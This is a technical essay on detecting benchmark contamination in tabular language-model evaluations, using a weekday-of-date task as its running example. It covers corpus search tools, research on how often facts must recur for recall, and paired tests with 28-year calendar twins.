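Some tasks have a shortcut that does not depend on any memorised fact about the item. In the Udemy dataset, the model sorts online courses into four subjects using columns that include the course title. Even an invented title, such as "Learn guitar in 30 days", reveals the subject. Gorla and Puduppully note that this is probably a text classification task that an ordinary language model can solve. Their results support this, since a version of Llama 3-8B that they fine-tuned on general instructions, without tables, scored 94.2 percent, against a majority baseline of 31.6 percent. They still include the dataset in a list of five with documented contamination, although they report no Udemy records in T4. A score on this task may overstate a model's ability to reason over tables, but a search of the training data would not reveal the shortcut.

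In the price datasets, numbers in the prompt can give away the answer. One question asks which range contains Bitcoin's closing price on 27 May 2019, and one of the options runs from about 7,698 to 20,297 dollars. The prompt gives an adjusted closing price of 8,805.78. Adjusted prices differ from ordinary ones only when a share has split or paid a dividend, so for Bitcoin the two are identical, and the model only has to pick the range that contains that number. Removing the adjusted price would not help much, because the day's opening, highest and lowest prices all fall in the same range.

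This is target leakage, but the task can also be answered by recall, because price archives pair the date with the closing price. The deletion test can distinguish the two. A model that still succeeds when given only the date must remember something about past prices, even if only roughly how high they were that year, whereas one that succeeds with only the adjusted price may just be comparing numbers.

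Models do not always use a shortcut on the list. The version of Llama 3-8B with general instruction training scored 32.6 percent on the Bitcoin task, a few points above the majority baseline, even though the input included the adjusted price. Another version, also trained to choose among four ranges on other datasets, scored 82.9 percent.

One way to check on paper whether a shortcut depends on recall is to invent an item. A model could classify a course that does not exist or compare prices in an imaginary currency, so neither shortcut requires recall of the item. No model could recall the type of a newly invented Pokémon. Dates fall between these cases because a model can use either a formula or lookup. The formula still works for a day in the year 2750, but lookup almost certainly does not.

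### Whether recall is legitimate knowledge

One could object that there is nothing wrong with recalling a weekday. A person who remembers that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday knows what day it was. Users who ask a model for a weekday want the right one, and have no reason to care how the model found it. Every calculation also relies on some recall, since even someone who applies Zeller's formula has to remember the formula and that seven sevens are 49.

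The objection is right about the answer, but people also use a benchmark score to predict performance on other questions. DG's 93.7 percent accurately measured how well he knew the weekdays for dates from 1985 to 2007. Anyone who took it as a measure of his ability to work out weekdays would have expected a similar score for 2010, and would have been wrong by about 60 points.

Remembering a method or a multiplication table helps a model work out the weekday of any date, whereas remembering that one date was a Tuesday answers only one question. A model that has memorised the weekday on which certain months began, and counts from there, falls in between. It can reason a little, and it would score as well on any other day in those months, but not on days in other months. A claim about reasoning therefore depends on how much of each answer the model has stored.

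Whether a route counts as leakage therefore depends on what the evaluator claims. The table compares the same three routes across three tests that could all use the same weekday questions.

| What the score is meant to show | Lookup | Formula | Counting from a solved row |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many dates the model knows by heart (a trivia exam) | Legitimate | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Calendar reasoning | Shortcut | Legitimate | Legitimate |
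| Reasoning over tables | Shortcut | Shortcut | Doubtful |

The objection fully holds for the trivia exam, because the exam measures recall, and a model that calculated its answers would get a misleading score. It fails for the calendar-reasoning test, because a model could earn full marks without being able to reason about calendars. A developer could still use that score to support a narrower claim, such as that the model gives correct weekdays for recent dates. That claim would be fair and useful, but it would no longer be about reasoning.

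The objection doesn't matter for the table-reasoning test, because even a perfect calculation uses only one column. Counting from a solved row is a borderline case, because the model uses other rows of the table, but only their dates and weekdays. Evaluators following Gorla and Puduppully's recommendation would exclude the weekday task from a table-reasoning benchmark even if T4 contained no dates with their weekdays. The task is a sound test of calendar reasoning, and the score is in doubt only if the training data contains the answers.

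## Searching training data for the underlying facts

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the answers, using only the date and the weekday from each test item. The search has five steps:

1. Extract the key and the answer from each test item.
2. List the ways people write each of them.
3. Decide how close together they must be: in the same row, sentence or document.
4. Count the matches.
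5. Read a random sample of the matches.

Gorla and Puduppully took the first four steps for one date in one format. A count such as their 844 is hard to interpret without further checks, most of which take little effort.

### Written forms

| | Forms to search for |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | 2021-11-30; 11/30/2021; 30/11/2021; 30.11.2021; 20211130; Nov 30, 2021; 30 November 2021; 44530 |
| Tuesday | Tuesday; TUESDAY; Tue; Tues; 2 |

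The last form of the date, 44530, is the number Excel stores for it. Combining the eight forms of the date with the five forms of the weekday gives 40 queries for one test item, and weekday names in other languages, such as mardi and Dienstag, add more. A short program can generate them all.

A bare 2 appears in so many table rows that searching for it makes sense only in a column known to hold weekdays. Even there, 2 means Tuesday only if Monday is 1. Tuesday is 1 in programs that number Monday as 0, and 3 in spreadsheets that number Sunday as 1.

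Dates with slashes can be ambiguous. In the United States, 03/04/2021 is 4 March, a Thursday, while in Britain it is 3 April, a Saturday. This affects the 132 dates a year whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, so it does not affect 30 November.

### How close together

The natural unit to search is the row in a table, because a row usually describes one event, and the sentence in prose. Whole documents are easier to search but produce many accidental matches. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted a test item as contaminated if all its input fields occurred somewhere in one document, and calls the result an upper bound on exact matches. The longest document it found in the Pile and RedPajama, two public training corpora, is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens. A text that long probably contains the names of all seven weekdays, so a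 search for a date and a weekday would match any date in it with every weekday.

A fixed window, such as 100 tokens, works for prose but can fail for tables. If a table has one row per day and each row is 20 tokens long, a window around 30 November also includes the rows for 29 November and 1 December, which contain "Monday" and "Wednesday".

### Searching for wrong answers

A date and a weekday can appear together by chance, for example in a news story of 30 November about a football match on Saturday. To estimate how often this happens, the evaluator repeats the search with the six wrong weekdays. The invented counts below illustrate what such a search might return for 2021-11-30.

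| Weekday in the query | Matches in the same row | Matches in the same document |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 2,950 |
| **Tuesday** | **410** | **3,300** |
| Wednesday | 9 | 3,050 |
| Thursday | 5 | 2,900 |
| Friday | 7 | 3,100 |
| Saturday | 2 | 1,900 |
| Sunday | 1 | 1,800 |

A rough estimate of the genuine matches is:

genuine matches ≈ matches with the right answer − average matches with a wrong answer

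Within rows, the wrong weekdays average 5 matches, so about 405 of the 410 matches with Tuesday are probably genuine. Within documents, the same calculation gives about 680 out of 3,300, which is too many because "Saturday" and "Sunday" appear less often in these documents whatever the date, and this lowers the average for the wrong weekdays. The four other working days average 3,000, only 300 fewer than Tuesday. An evaluator can correct for this by running all seven searches on seven dates, one for each weekday, so that every weekday is the right answer once and a wrong answer six times.

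Gorla and Puduppully do not describe such a control. Most of their matches are probably genuine, because a row in a log of late buses tends to have only one date, so a weekday in the same row most likely belongs to that date. They could have confirmed this with six more queries.

Wrong weekdays can have high counts even when the matches are not accidental. The table with one row per day gives the right weekday for every date, but a 100-token window would span several rows and find 30 November with Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday about equally often. Searching row by row avoids this problem.

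The control also works for other facts, as long as the wrong answers are of the same kind as the right one. For a question about the capital of Australia, Sydney is a good wrong answer to try, since many texts mention it together with Australia. If Canberra and Sydney both appear with Australia thousands of times, the evaluator has learned only that the corpus contains texts about Australia. The evaluator would then have to add the word "capital" to the query.

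### Reading the matches and counting their sources

A search query that works well in one corpus can fail in another, so the evaluator should read some matches from every large source. Elazar and colleagues used search patterns to find personal information in ten corpora and checked 100 random examples of each type. The pattern for e-mail addresses was right every time in RedPajama but only 43 percent of the time in the Pile. The pattern for phone numbers was right 94 percent of the time in RedPajama but only 7 percent in LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions.

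Short queries are especially prone to false alarms. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web text for benchmark questions and had a language model sort the matches. Depending on the corpus, 1 to 3 percent of the matches were false alarms, which happened when the question was very short. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" comes from a test of common sense, but it also appeared in a list of unrelated sentences. A query containing only a date and a weekday is even shorter, so it probably produces false alarms more often.

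The evaluator should also count how many separate sources the matches come from, because training corpora contain many copies of the same text. Elazar and colleagues compared hashes (short fingerprints) of each document's text and found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. This method finds only identical copies, and a corpus can also contain many pages that are nearly the same. C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed exact duplicates, still contained large groups of pages that a website had generated from one template, such as a page for each phone number in a directory.

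The number of records matters for memorisation because each copy a model trains on is another chance to learn the pair. The number of sources indicates whether the finding depends on one unusual file. The power grid records are all in one archive, but removing them would still leave 207 of the 844 records in T4, spread across 23 other archives, so the finding does not depend on the grid data.

### Estimating coverage

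To judge how much of a score recall could explain, the evaluator needs to know what share of the answers is in the training data. For a small test, searching for every item is best. If reading the matches would take too long, a random sample of items is enough. The sample should be drawn from the whole test, because the rows may be in order. A workout log, for example, is usually sorted by date, so its first 100 rows might span only a few months. One genuine match is enough to count a sampled row's answer as present in the training data.

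Suppose the evaluator samples 100 workouts and finds the right weekday for 92 of their dates. The best estimate of coverage is then 92 percent, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the share found, n the size of the sample and z is 1.96 (for 95 percent confidence), the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

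With p = 0.92 and n = 100, the interval runs from 85 to 96 percent.

That is precise enough to test whether recall explains a score. If a model recalls every attested date and gives the most frequent weekday for the rest, its expected accuracy on the Peloton data is:

coverage + (1 − coverage) × 0.21

This is 94 percent if coverage is 92 percent, and 97 percent at the upper end of the interval. Tabula-8B scored 99.4 percent. If a search of T4 found 92 dates out of 100, recall from T4 could not account for the whole score. Either the model got the remaining answers some other way, or the search missed some of the forms in which they appear in T4.

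Searching for one date gives almost no evidence of how much of the test a corpus covers. Even if Gorla and Puduppully had picked their date at random, a corpus that covered only 5 percent of the test would have produced a match one time in 20.

Coverage also depends on how much of the corpus the evaluator searched. Gorla and Puduppully recommend that evaluators report this proportion, along with their method and the results of any fuzzier matching.

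### Tools for open corpora

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. The type of index determines what the tool can find.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts phrases using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "Tuesday, November 30, 2021" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then counts the entries from one to the other by subtracting their places in the list. Doubling the corpus adds only one more halving to each search, which is why infini-gram can count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds.

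The tool can also search for two separate strings, such as a date and a weekday with other words between them. Its documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, lists several restrictions:

- The strings must be within 100 tokens of each other, or up to 1,000 if the user changes the setting.
- If either string occurs more than 50,000 times, as "Tuesday" surely does, the program checks only a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. This can produce a count of zero for words that do occur together, such as "birds" and "oil".
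- Matches must begin and end at token boundaries. A date after a space may begin with a different token from the same date after a comma, so a query could miss dates in tables saved as comma-separated text.

An evaluator can get around the second restriction by searching for the date alone, downloading the matching documents, and using a separate program to count how often each weekday appears in them. This also produces the counts for the six wrong weekdays.

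Xu and colleagues' Infini-gram mini uses an index 44 percent as large as the corpus, while a suffix array is several times as large. Its FM-index stores the character that comes just before each sorted entry in the text. Nearly every entry that begins with "uesday" has a "T" before it, so the stored characters form long runs of the same letter, which compress well. The program can then discard the text and most of the sorted list, and reconstruct them when needed.

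Tracing a match back to its place in the text is slow, however, and Xu and colleagues consider searching for two separate strings impractical. The tool can find "Tuesday, November 30, 2021" but not a row with the date at one end and the weekday at the other. For a rare date, the evaluator can instead fetch the surrounding text, up to 10,000 characters on each side according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. Queries are case-sensitive, but they can start and end at any character, so token boundaries do not matter. Infini-News applies the same type of index to news articles and can limit a search to certain years of collection.

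Elazar and colleagues chose an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. To find documents with both a date and a weekday, the program keeps the documents that appear on both lists. This works well for separate strings, but the strings may be thousands of words apart in a matching document.

All these tools require the exact wording. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *SoftMatcha 2* by comparing word embeddings. Their program accepts a passage if its words are close enough to those in the query and in the same order, allowing some extra or missing words. They tried it on 2,564 benchmark questions. Exact matching flagged 338, and the soft search flagged 36 more, of which they confirmed 29 by hand. In 11 of those, the corpus contained the same kind of question with details such as the numbers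 changed.

This tolerance is a disadvantage when searching for weekdays, because a query for "Tuesday" would probably also return "Wednesday", just as a query for Olympic gold medallists returned silver medallists too. The program compares word by word, so it also cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

Searching for facts about people, places and organisations calls for an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database. The linker gives "U.S.", "United States" and "America" the same identifier, and the evaluator counts the documents that contain the identifiers for both the key and the answer. Linkers make mistakes with names that have several meanings, such as "Georgia", and can miss indirect references such as "the country".

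Even perfect linking would not find every relevant fact. Xu and colleagues give the example of a science test question about what a red-tailed hawk would be most likely to swoop down on. The answer is a gecko, and a document in the Pile includes the fact that hawks eat lizards. A program could connect the two only if it also had the information that a gecko is a lizard.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's answer instead of the test item. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, keeps the most unusual ones (about one for every 20 tokens of the answer), and shows up to ten documents for each. If a model answers only "Tuesday", the tool has one very common word to trace. An answer such as "30 November 2021 was a Tuesday" might lead to a source, but only to one with the same wording. OLMoTrace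 works with the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data. The announcement of Olmo 3, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in November 2025, lists the tool as a feature.

The table shows which text the tools cover.

| Tool | Text covered | Main weakness in a weekday search |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Training data of Olmo 2 (4.6 trillion tokens), DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 | Possible false zeros for common words |
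| Infini-gram mini | Common Crawl from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, the Pile (about 83 terabytes in all) | One string at a time |
| What's In My Big Data | Ten corpora from 2023 or earlier, including C4, RedPajama and the Pile | Counts whole documents |
| SoftMatcha 2 | FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages (1.4 trillion tokens) | Probably confuses weekdays |
| OLMoTrace | Full training data of the supported Olmo models | Needs an answer that repeats the source's wording |

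### Why tables are harder

None of these indexes covers T4, and tables cause problems that prose does not. Column order has no meaning, so two copies of a table can contain the same data but share hardly any run of text. Copies may also have different column names, as the labour force data did, or extra columns. Gorla and Puduppully note that popular datasets such as stock prices circulate on many websites in slightly different versions. A search for whole rows has to allow for all these differences.

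Program code poses a similar problem, because programmers can rename variables without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source, because every new name broke up the matching text. OLMoTrace did better than the other method on passages of 7 tokens, because few of those passages contained a renamed variable.

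Searching for an association has the same advantage as searching for a short passage. The query contains two values and no column names, so it still works if a table's columns are renamed or reordered, provided the program checks each row as a whole. But the search can miss a table with separate columns for the year, month and day, or a timetable with the weekdays as column headings and the date only in its title. A search for "Tuesday" also misses tables that number the weekdays.

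A program can find weekday columns even when the weekdays are stored as numbers, because it can calculate the weekday of any date. It looks for columns of dates, works out the weekday of each date, and checks whether the values in any other column of the table follow the same weekly pattern. A column that has one value on every Tuesday, another on every Wednesday, and so on through the week must contain weekdays, whatever its name, language or numbering. The table should cover several weeks, because with only two or three dates many columns would fit the pattern by accident. One such search of T4 would collect every date that appears in the same row as its weekday, and the evaluator could compare that list with the whole test. Most other facts cannot be calculated, so searching for them requires a reference list of right answers.

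The tables in T4 are hard to search because they are stored in Parquet, a compressed format that keeps the values of each column together. A program has to open every file and rebuild the rows before it can search them. Where a complete search is impractical, searching a random sample of archives would still find widespread pairs. If a pair is in 24 of 150 archives, as theirs was, a random sample of 15 will include at least one of those 24 archives 94 percent of the time. A pair in only one archive would turn up just 10 percent of the time.

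### Misses, hits and unsearched data

Even if a search finds nothing, the data may contain the pair in a format that the evaluator did not try. The model also might not need that pair, because it could use a date 28 years away that does appear in the data.

A match does not show that the model learned anything from it. Developers may train on only part of a corpus, as Gardner and colleagues did with T4, and a model can forget a pair that it has seen only once or twice. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's output. Influence functions estimate more directly how much a particular training document shaped a particular answer, but in 2025 Liu and colleagues considered them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Researchers have since used them on open models, and Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*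 (2026) describes a study that traced a model's social reasoning to its training documents.

Even a complete search of T4, the fine-tuning corpus, would miss the data Meta used to train Llama 3. Meta has not published that data, so an evaluator can only search similar text. DCLM-baseline, which has web pages up to 2022, is a better substitute than the Common Crawl collections in infini-gram mini, which date from 2025, after Llama 3 came out. If DCLM-baseline contained most of the test dates with their weekdays, Llama 3's training data probably included many of them too, but the search could not show which pages Meta had kept.

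The Olmo models avoid this problem because the public indexes include the data from every stage of their training. An evaluator who wanted to know how much a weekday test leaks could run it on Olmo 2 and search all of its training data. But the result would apply to Olmo 2, not to Tabula-8B.

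## How often a fact must recur before a model can recall it

A search of the training data can count how often a fact occurs. In T4, for example, 844 records pair 30 November 2021 with "Tuesday". A model is generally more likely to recall a fact that occurs more often, but no number of repetitions guarantees recall. In one experiment, ten repetitions clearly raised the probability that a model assigned to an invented fact. In another, a small model had learned almost nothing after about 3,000 repetitions. Recall also depends on the size of the model, the wording of the repetitions and the rest of the training data.

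### How scattered repetitions add up

Each adjustment in training makes a token more probable after the text that preceded it. A bus record and a power grid record have little in common, but if both contain "2021-11-30" followed by "Tuesday", training on each makes "Tuesday" more probable after that date. The bus stop and the number of megawatts differ from record to record, so the adjustments for them do not add up. A model can therefore learn which weekday the date fell on without being able to reproduce any of the records.

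Suppose that a model starts with all seven weekdays equally likely, so the odds of "Tuesday" are 1 to 6, and that each record raises those odds by 10 percent. After n records, the odds are:

1.1ⁿ / 6

The odds of the model answering "Tuesday", the correct day, pass 1 to 1 after 19 records and 9 to 1 after 42. A model that always gives its most probable answer would be right much sooner, because "Tuesday" only has to be more probable than each of the other six days.

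Real models also forget between repetitions. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the learning and the forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo and inserted descriptions of invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 descriptions ten times in identical wording, 40 others ten times in new wording each time, and 40 only once. The repetitions were 100 training steps apart.

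Each insertion immediately raised the probability of the right words in test sentences about the subject. The probability then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated. Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but those larger gains also faded faster, and by the end the two were about equal. The model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) gained more from each insertion than the one with 1 billion.

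The share of the gain that the model lost grew with the logarithm of the time since the last insertion:

share lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For identical copies in the larger model, *a* was about 0.25 midway through pretraining, so every tenfold increase in the number of steps removed a quarter of the original gain. Extending this line, Chang and colleagues estimated that the whole gain would disappear after about 100 billion tokens, or after about 3 billion with training batches one sixteenth the size. They suggest that a model may never learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, however long it trains.

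These estimates extend far beyond the 1,500 steps over which the researchers measured the model's forgetting. The researchers also measured only probabilities, not whether the model would have answered a question correctly.

### Recalling a fact and reciting a passage

A model can recite a passage and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography contained six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. They pretrained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

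When each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order, the models completed the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A larger model and 1,350 passes over the text did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Shuffling the sentences into five different orders, without rewording them, was enough to reach 70 percent.

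To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the biographies always gave facts in the same order, a classifier reading the state just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time, but one reading it just before the employer appeared was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text instead of to the name. Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33 percent, because they always came directly after the name.

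The same could happen with tables. A model trained on a single bus timetable might link "Tuesday" to a combination of route, stop and date, and fail when only the date is present. The matches in T4 come from tables with very different columns, and often only the date and the weekday stay the same. Scattering the pair across unrelated sources probably makes it easier to learn, and also makes the leak harder to find. The 637 power grid records add less variety than the same number of records from unrelated sources would, because they share the same typical columns.

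The format of the training data matters too. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the pretraining data, and the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Tabula-8B's training was closer to this experiment, because its training rows had the same question format as the test.

Word order can make a count misleading. Most language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so "Tuesday, 30 November 2021" gives practice at predicting a date from a weekday, which is the reverse of the test question. English text often puts the weekday first, so a search of web pages could return thousands of genuine matches that give the model little direct practice. Tabula-8B's training format avoided this problem by always putting the answer last.

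### Frequency and accuracy in web text

Controlled experiments use invented facts, but researchers have found a similar pattern with real ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered 25 percent of questions correctly with about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent with about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

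The number of documents containing both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the count for the subject or the answer alone. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, accuracy had no relationship with the number of documents containing only the subject or only the answer. This suggests that, for the weekday task, how often a date appears with its weekday matters much more than how often the date appears overall.

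Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder for people. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few. This is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy, although part of the fall is probably because the deletions removed about 30 percent of C4 and shortened training by as much.

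Their counts were noisy. Of the 300 documents they read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) reduced this noise by having a language model check that each document answered the question. They tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirming documents as on questions with 1 to 5. A model with 561 million parameters showed no such increase and got at most about 1 percent of questions right.

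Gu, Jedidi and Lin also looked at questions for which they found no confirming document in the training data. In a set of real Google queries, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 0.8 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 20 percent of those with at least one confirming document. A model can sometimes name the right weekday without having seen it in training, because it can calculate the answer or guess correctly one time in seven.

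Different ways of writing the same key seem to reinforce one another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often the training data of Pythia-12B, another open model, mentions something under any name with how often it uses the exact name in the question. Both counts were related to accuracy, but the count for all names predicted it better. If dates behave the same way, records with "2021-11-30" help a model answer questions that use "11/30/2021", and an evaluator should add up the matches for all formats.

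Larger models need fewer repetitions. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models recall as an S-shaped function of model size and topic frequency, so more of one can make up for less of the other. But raising the score on one low-frequency topic to 0.90 through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as in the largest model tested. The data are observational, so the paper notes that only controlled pretraining could show how much of the effect is due to frequency.

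### Exposures and storage space

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used similar biographies to measure how much information models can store. They call each appearance of a fact during training an exposure, whatever its wording. Their models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

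These numbers measure how much a model can hold when it has more facts to learn than space to store them, not how many exposures a single fact needs. A model has ample space for weekdays. Choosing one of seven days takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the weekdays of all 1,096 dates in a three-year workout log take about 3,100 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill about 1,500 of Tabula-8B's 8 billion parameters.

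Other training data can still reduce how many facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts text that contained no useful facts, their models stored far less. The figures for mixed data below are derived from the reductions they report.

| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter, biographies only | Bits per parameter, with seven parts other text |
|---|---|---|
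| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| 600 | Not reported | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

With the other text included, raising the number of exposures from 100 to 300 increased storage more than sixfold. At 100 exposures, starting every biography with a special token cut the loss in storage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the token distinguished the text worth storing.

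*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even sharper effect in models trained on a mix of invented biographies and real web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts after about 3,000 appearances of each biography. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on more biographies, also recalled almost none after about 200 appearances of each. In shorter training runs, the larger model's accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up 30 percent of the data, then reached 80 percent when they made up 40 percent.

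They compare this to packing a bag of limited size. A model reduces its prediction errors most by using its capacity for whatever helps most often, and below a certain frequency, memorising a biography helps less than using the same capacity for something else. One of their remedies was to discard some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, and the model then memorised more biographies in total. Larger models reached the threshold when biographies made up a smaller share of the training data. How often a fact appears relative to the other things the model could learn therefore matters more than the number of times it is repeated.

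This is a reason not to apply the figure of 3,000 to Tabula-8B, which is more than 100 times the size of the smaller model. A weekday also contains far less information than a biography, and the same few thousand dates recur in a great many tables.

### When frequency reflects skill

Higher accuracy on frequent items does not always come from recall. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, on arithmetic with numbers below 100. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the model's training data, and calculated a performance gap:

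gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 25.5 percent of multiplications right. The gap in accuracy between the highest- and lowest-ranked questions was 69 percentage points when questions were ranked by how often one factor appeared in the training data, and 84 points when they were ranked by how often both factors appeared close together. For addition, where the model was right 81 percent of the time, the gaps were 29 and 32 points.

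Razeghi and colleagues tested whether memorised answers explained this by removing the combinations of numbers that the model got right more than 85 percent of the time. Accuracy on the rest still rose strongly with frequency, and they concluded that the effect goes beyond pure memorisation. But this crude filter would have kept a product that the model had memorised weakly and got right 60 percent of the time. Some of the most frequent numbers, such as 10 and 20, are also the easiest to multiply. The researchers acknowledge that other factors may be involved and make no causal claim. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so their behaviour can't be inferred from the size of these gaps.

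One of their tasks was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With two solved examples, GPT-J-6B was right 76.5 percent of the time, with a gap of up to 47 points. With 16 examples, it was right every time and the gap was zero. A model that calculates would be expected to show no gap, but so would a model that had memorised every answer, so the result does not prove that GPT-J-6B was calculating.

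Repetition can also teach a model a method for solving a problem. Gu, Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment, inspired by Ruis and colleagues (2024), in which models had to calculate the slope of the line through two points. They took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples using random coordinates. As the share of this corpus in the training data rose, accuracy on new random questions jumped, much as recall of the biographies had.

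Recall cannot explain that jump. There are 99 million possible questions, and a model with 70 million parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter has less than 1.5 bits for each question. That is far too little to record which of the many possible answers is correct, so the model must have learned at least part of a method for working out the answer.

Thousands of records that pair different dates with their weekdays might teach a model to calculate weekdays, while hundreds of records for the same date might teach it only that one answer. An evaluator should therefore count how often each date appears with its weekday, as well as the total number of such records in the training data. If a model does much better on common dates than on rare ones, it is probably not relying only on a general method. If it does equally well on both, it may be calculating, or it may have seen even the rare dates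 often enough to recall their weekdays.

### Applying these figures to the 844 matches

By the earlier estimates, Tabula-8B trained on between 10 and 68 of the 844 records, and even 10 exposures could have had a lasting effect. Ten exposures spread evenly over its 8 billion training tokens would be about 800 million tokens apart. Chang and colleagues expected gains to fade completely after roughly 3 to 9 billion tokens when training with small batches of 262,000 tokens, which is close to the 200,000 or so in each of Tabula-8B's training steps. On these figures, each exposure would have come well before the model had forgotten the previous one. The comparison is only approximate, because their model learned from ordinary web text with different training settings.

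The trivia results are harder to apply. On BLOOM-176B's curve, a question with 844 relevant documents would have about a 45 percent chance of a correct answer. Tabula-8B might answer correctly more often than that, because it chose from seven listed weekdays, whereas a trivia answer could be almost any name, and because most of the 844 records probably contain the answer, compared with a third of the trivia documents. But it might also do so less often, because it is much smaller than BLOOM-176B and trained on only a fraction of T4. The count makes recall of this date plausible but is not enough to estimate its probability.

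Coverage counts a date as attested whether it has one match or 844, although a model is much less likely to remember a date with one match. An evaluator can therefore also report how many test items fall into each frequency band. Gu, Jedidi and Lin, for example, used four bands: 1 to 5 matches, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and more than 50. If most of the dates were in the lowest band, 99 percent coverage would be much weaker evidence that recall could explain the score.

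## Testing a model whose training data is closed

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the training data of their main models, so an outside evaluator cannot search it for dates and their weekdays. The evaluator can still ask the model two sets of equally difficult questions that follow the same rule, where the answers to the first set appear in text much more often than the answers to the second. The model should do about equally well on both sets if it works out the answers, and worse on the second set if it recalls them.

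### A common date and a rare one

The years 2021 and 2049 have the same calendar, so 30 November is a Tuesday in both. A question asking for the weekday of either date has the same rule, format and answer. But people wrote logs, news reports and invoices on the 2021 date, and hardly anyone has had a reason to write the 2049 date yet.

An evaluator can convert a whole test this way. Adding 28 years to every date in a recent workout log leaves every weekday correct, so the answers and the majority baseline stay the same. Each question then has a second version with a rarer date, and the evaluator can compare the model's answers pair by pair.

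Suppose a model is right on 190 of 200 original dates and on 154 of their twins. Pairs on which it is right both times or wrong both times show no difference, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, uses only the other pairs. If b is the number of pairs in which the model is right only on the common date, and c the number in which it is right only on the rare date, the test statistic is:

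(b − c)² / (b + c)

With b = 46 and c = 10, this is about 23. If the two kinds of date were equally hard for the model, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so this model almost certainly does worse on the rare dates.

The model's accuracy falls from 95 to 77 percent, still far above the 14 percent expected from guessing. The model may calculate some weekdays, or it may remember many dates in 2049, since calendar websites publish weekdays far in advance. It could also have learned that the calendar repeats after 28 years. A fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that a model recalls weekdays than a steady score is that it calculates them.

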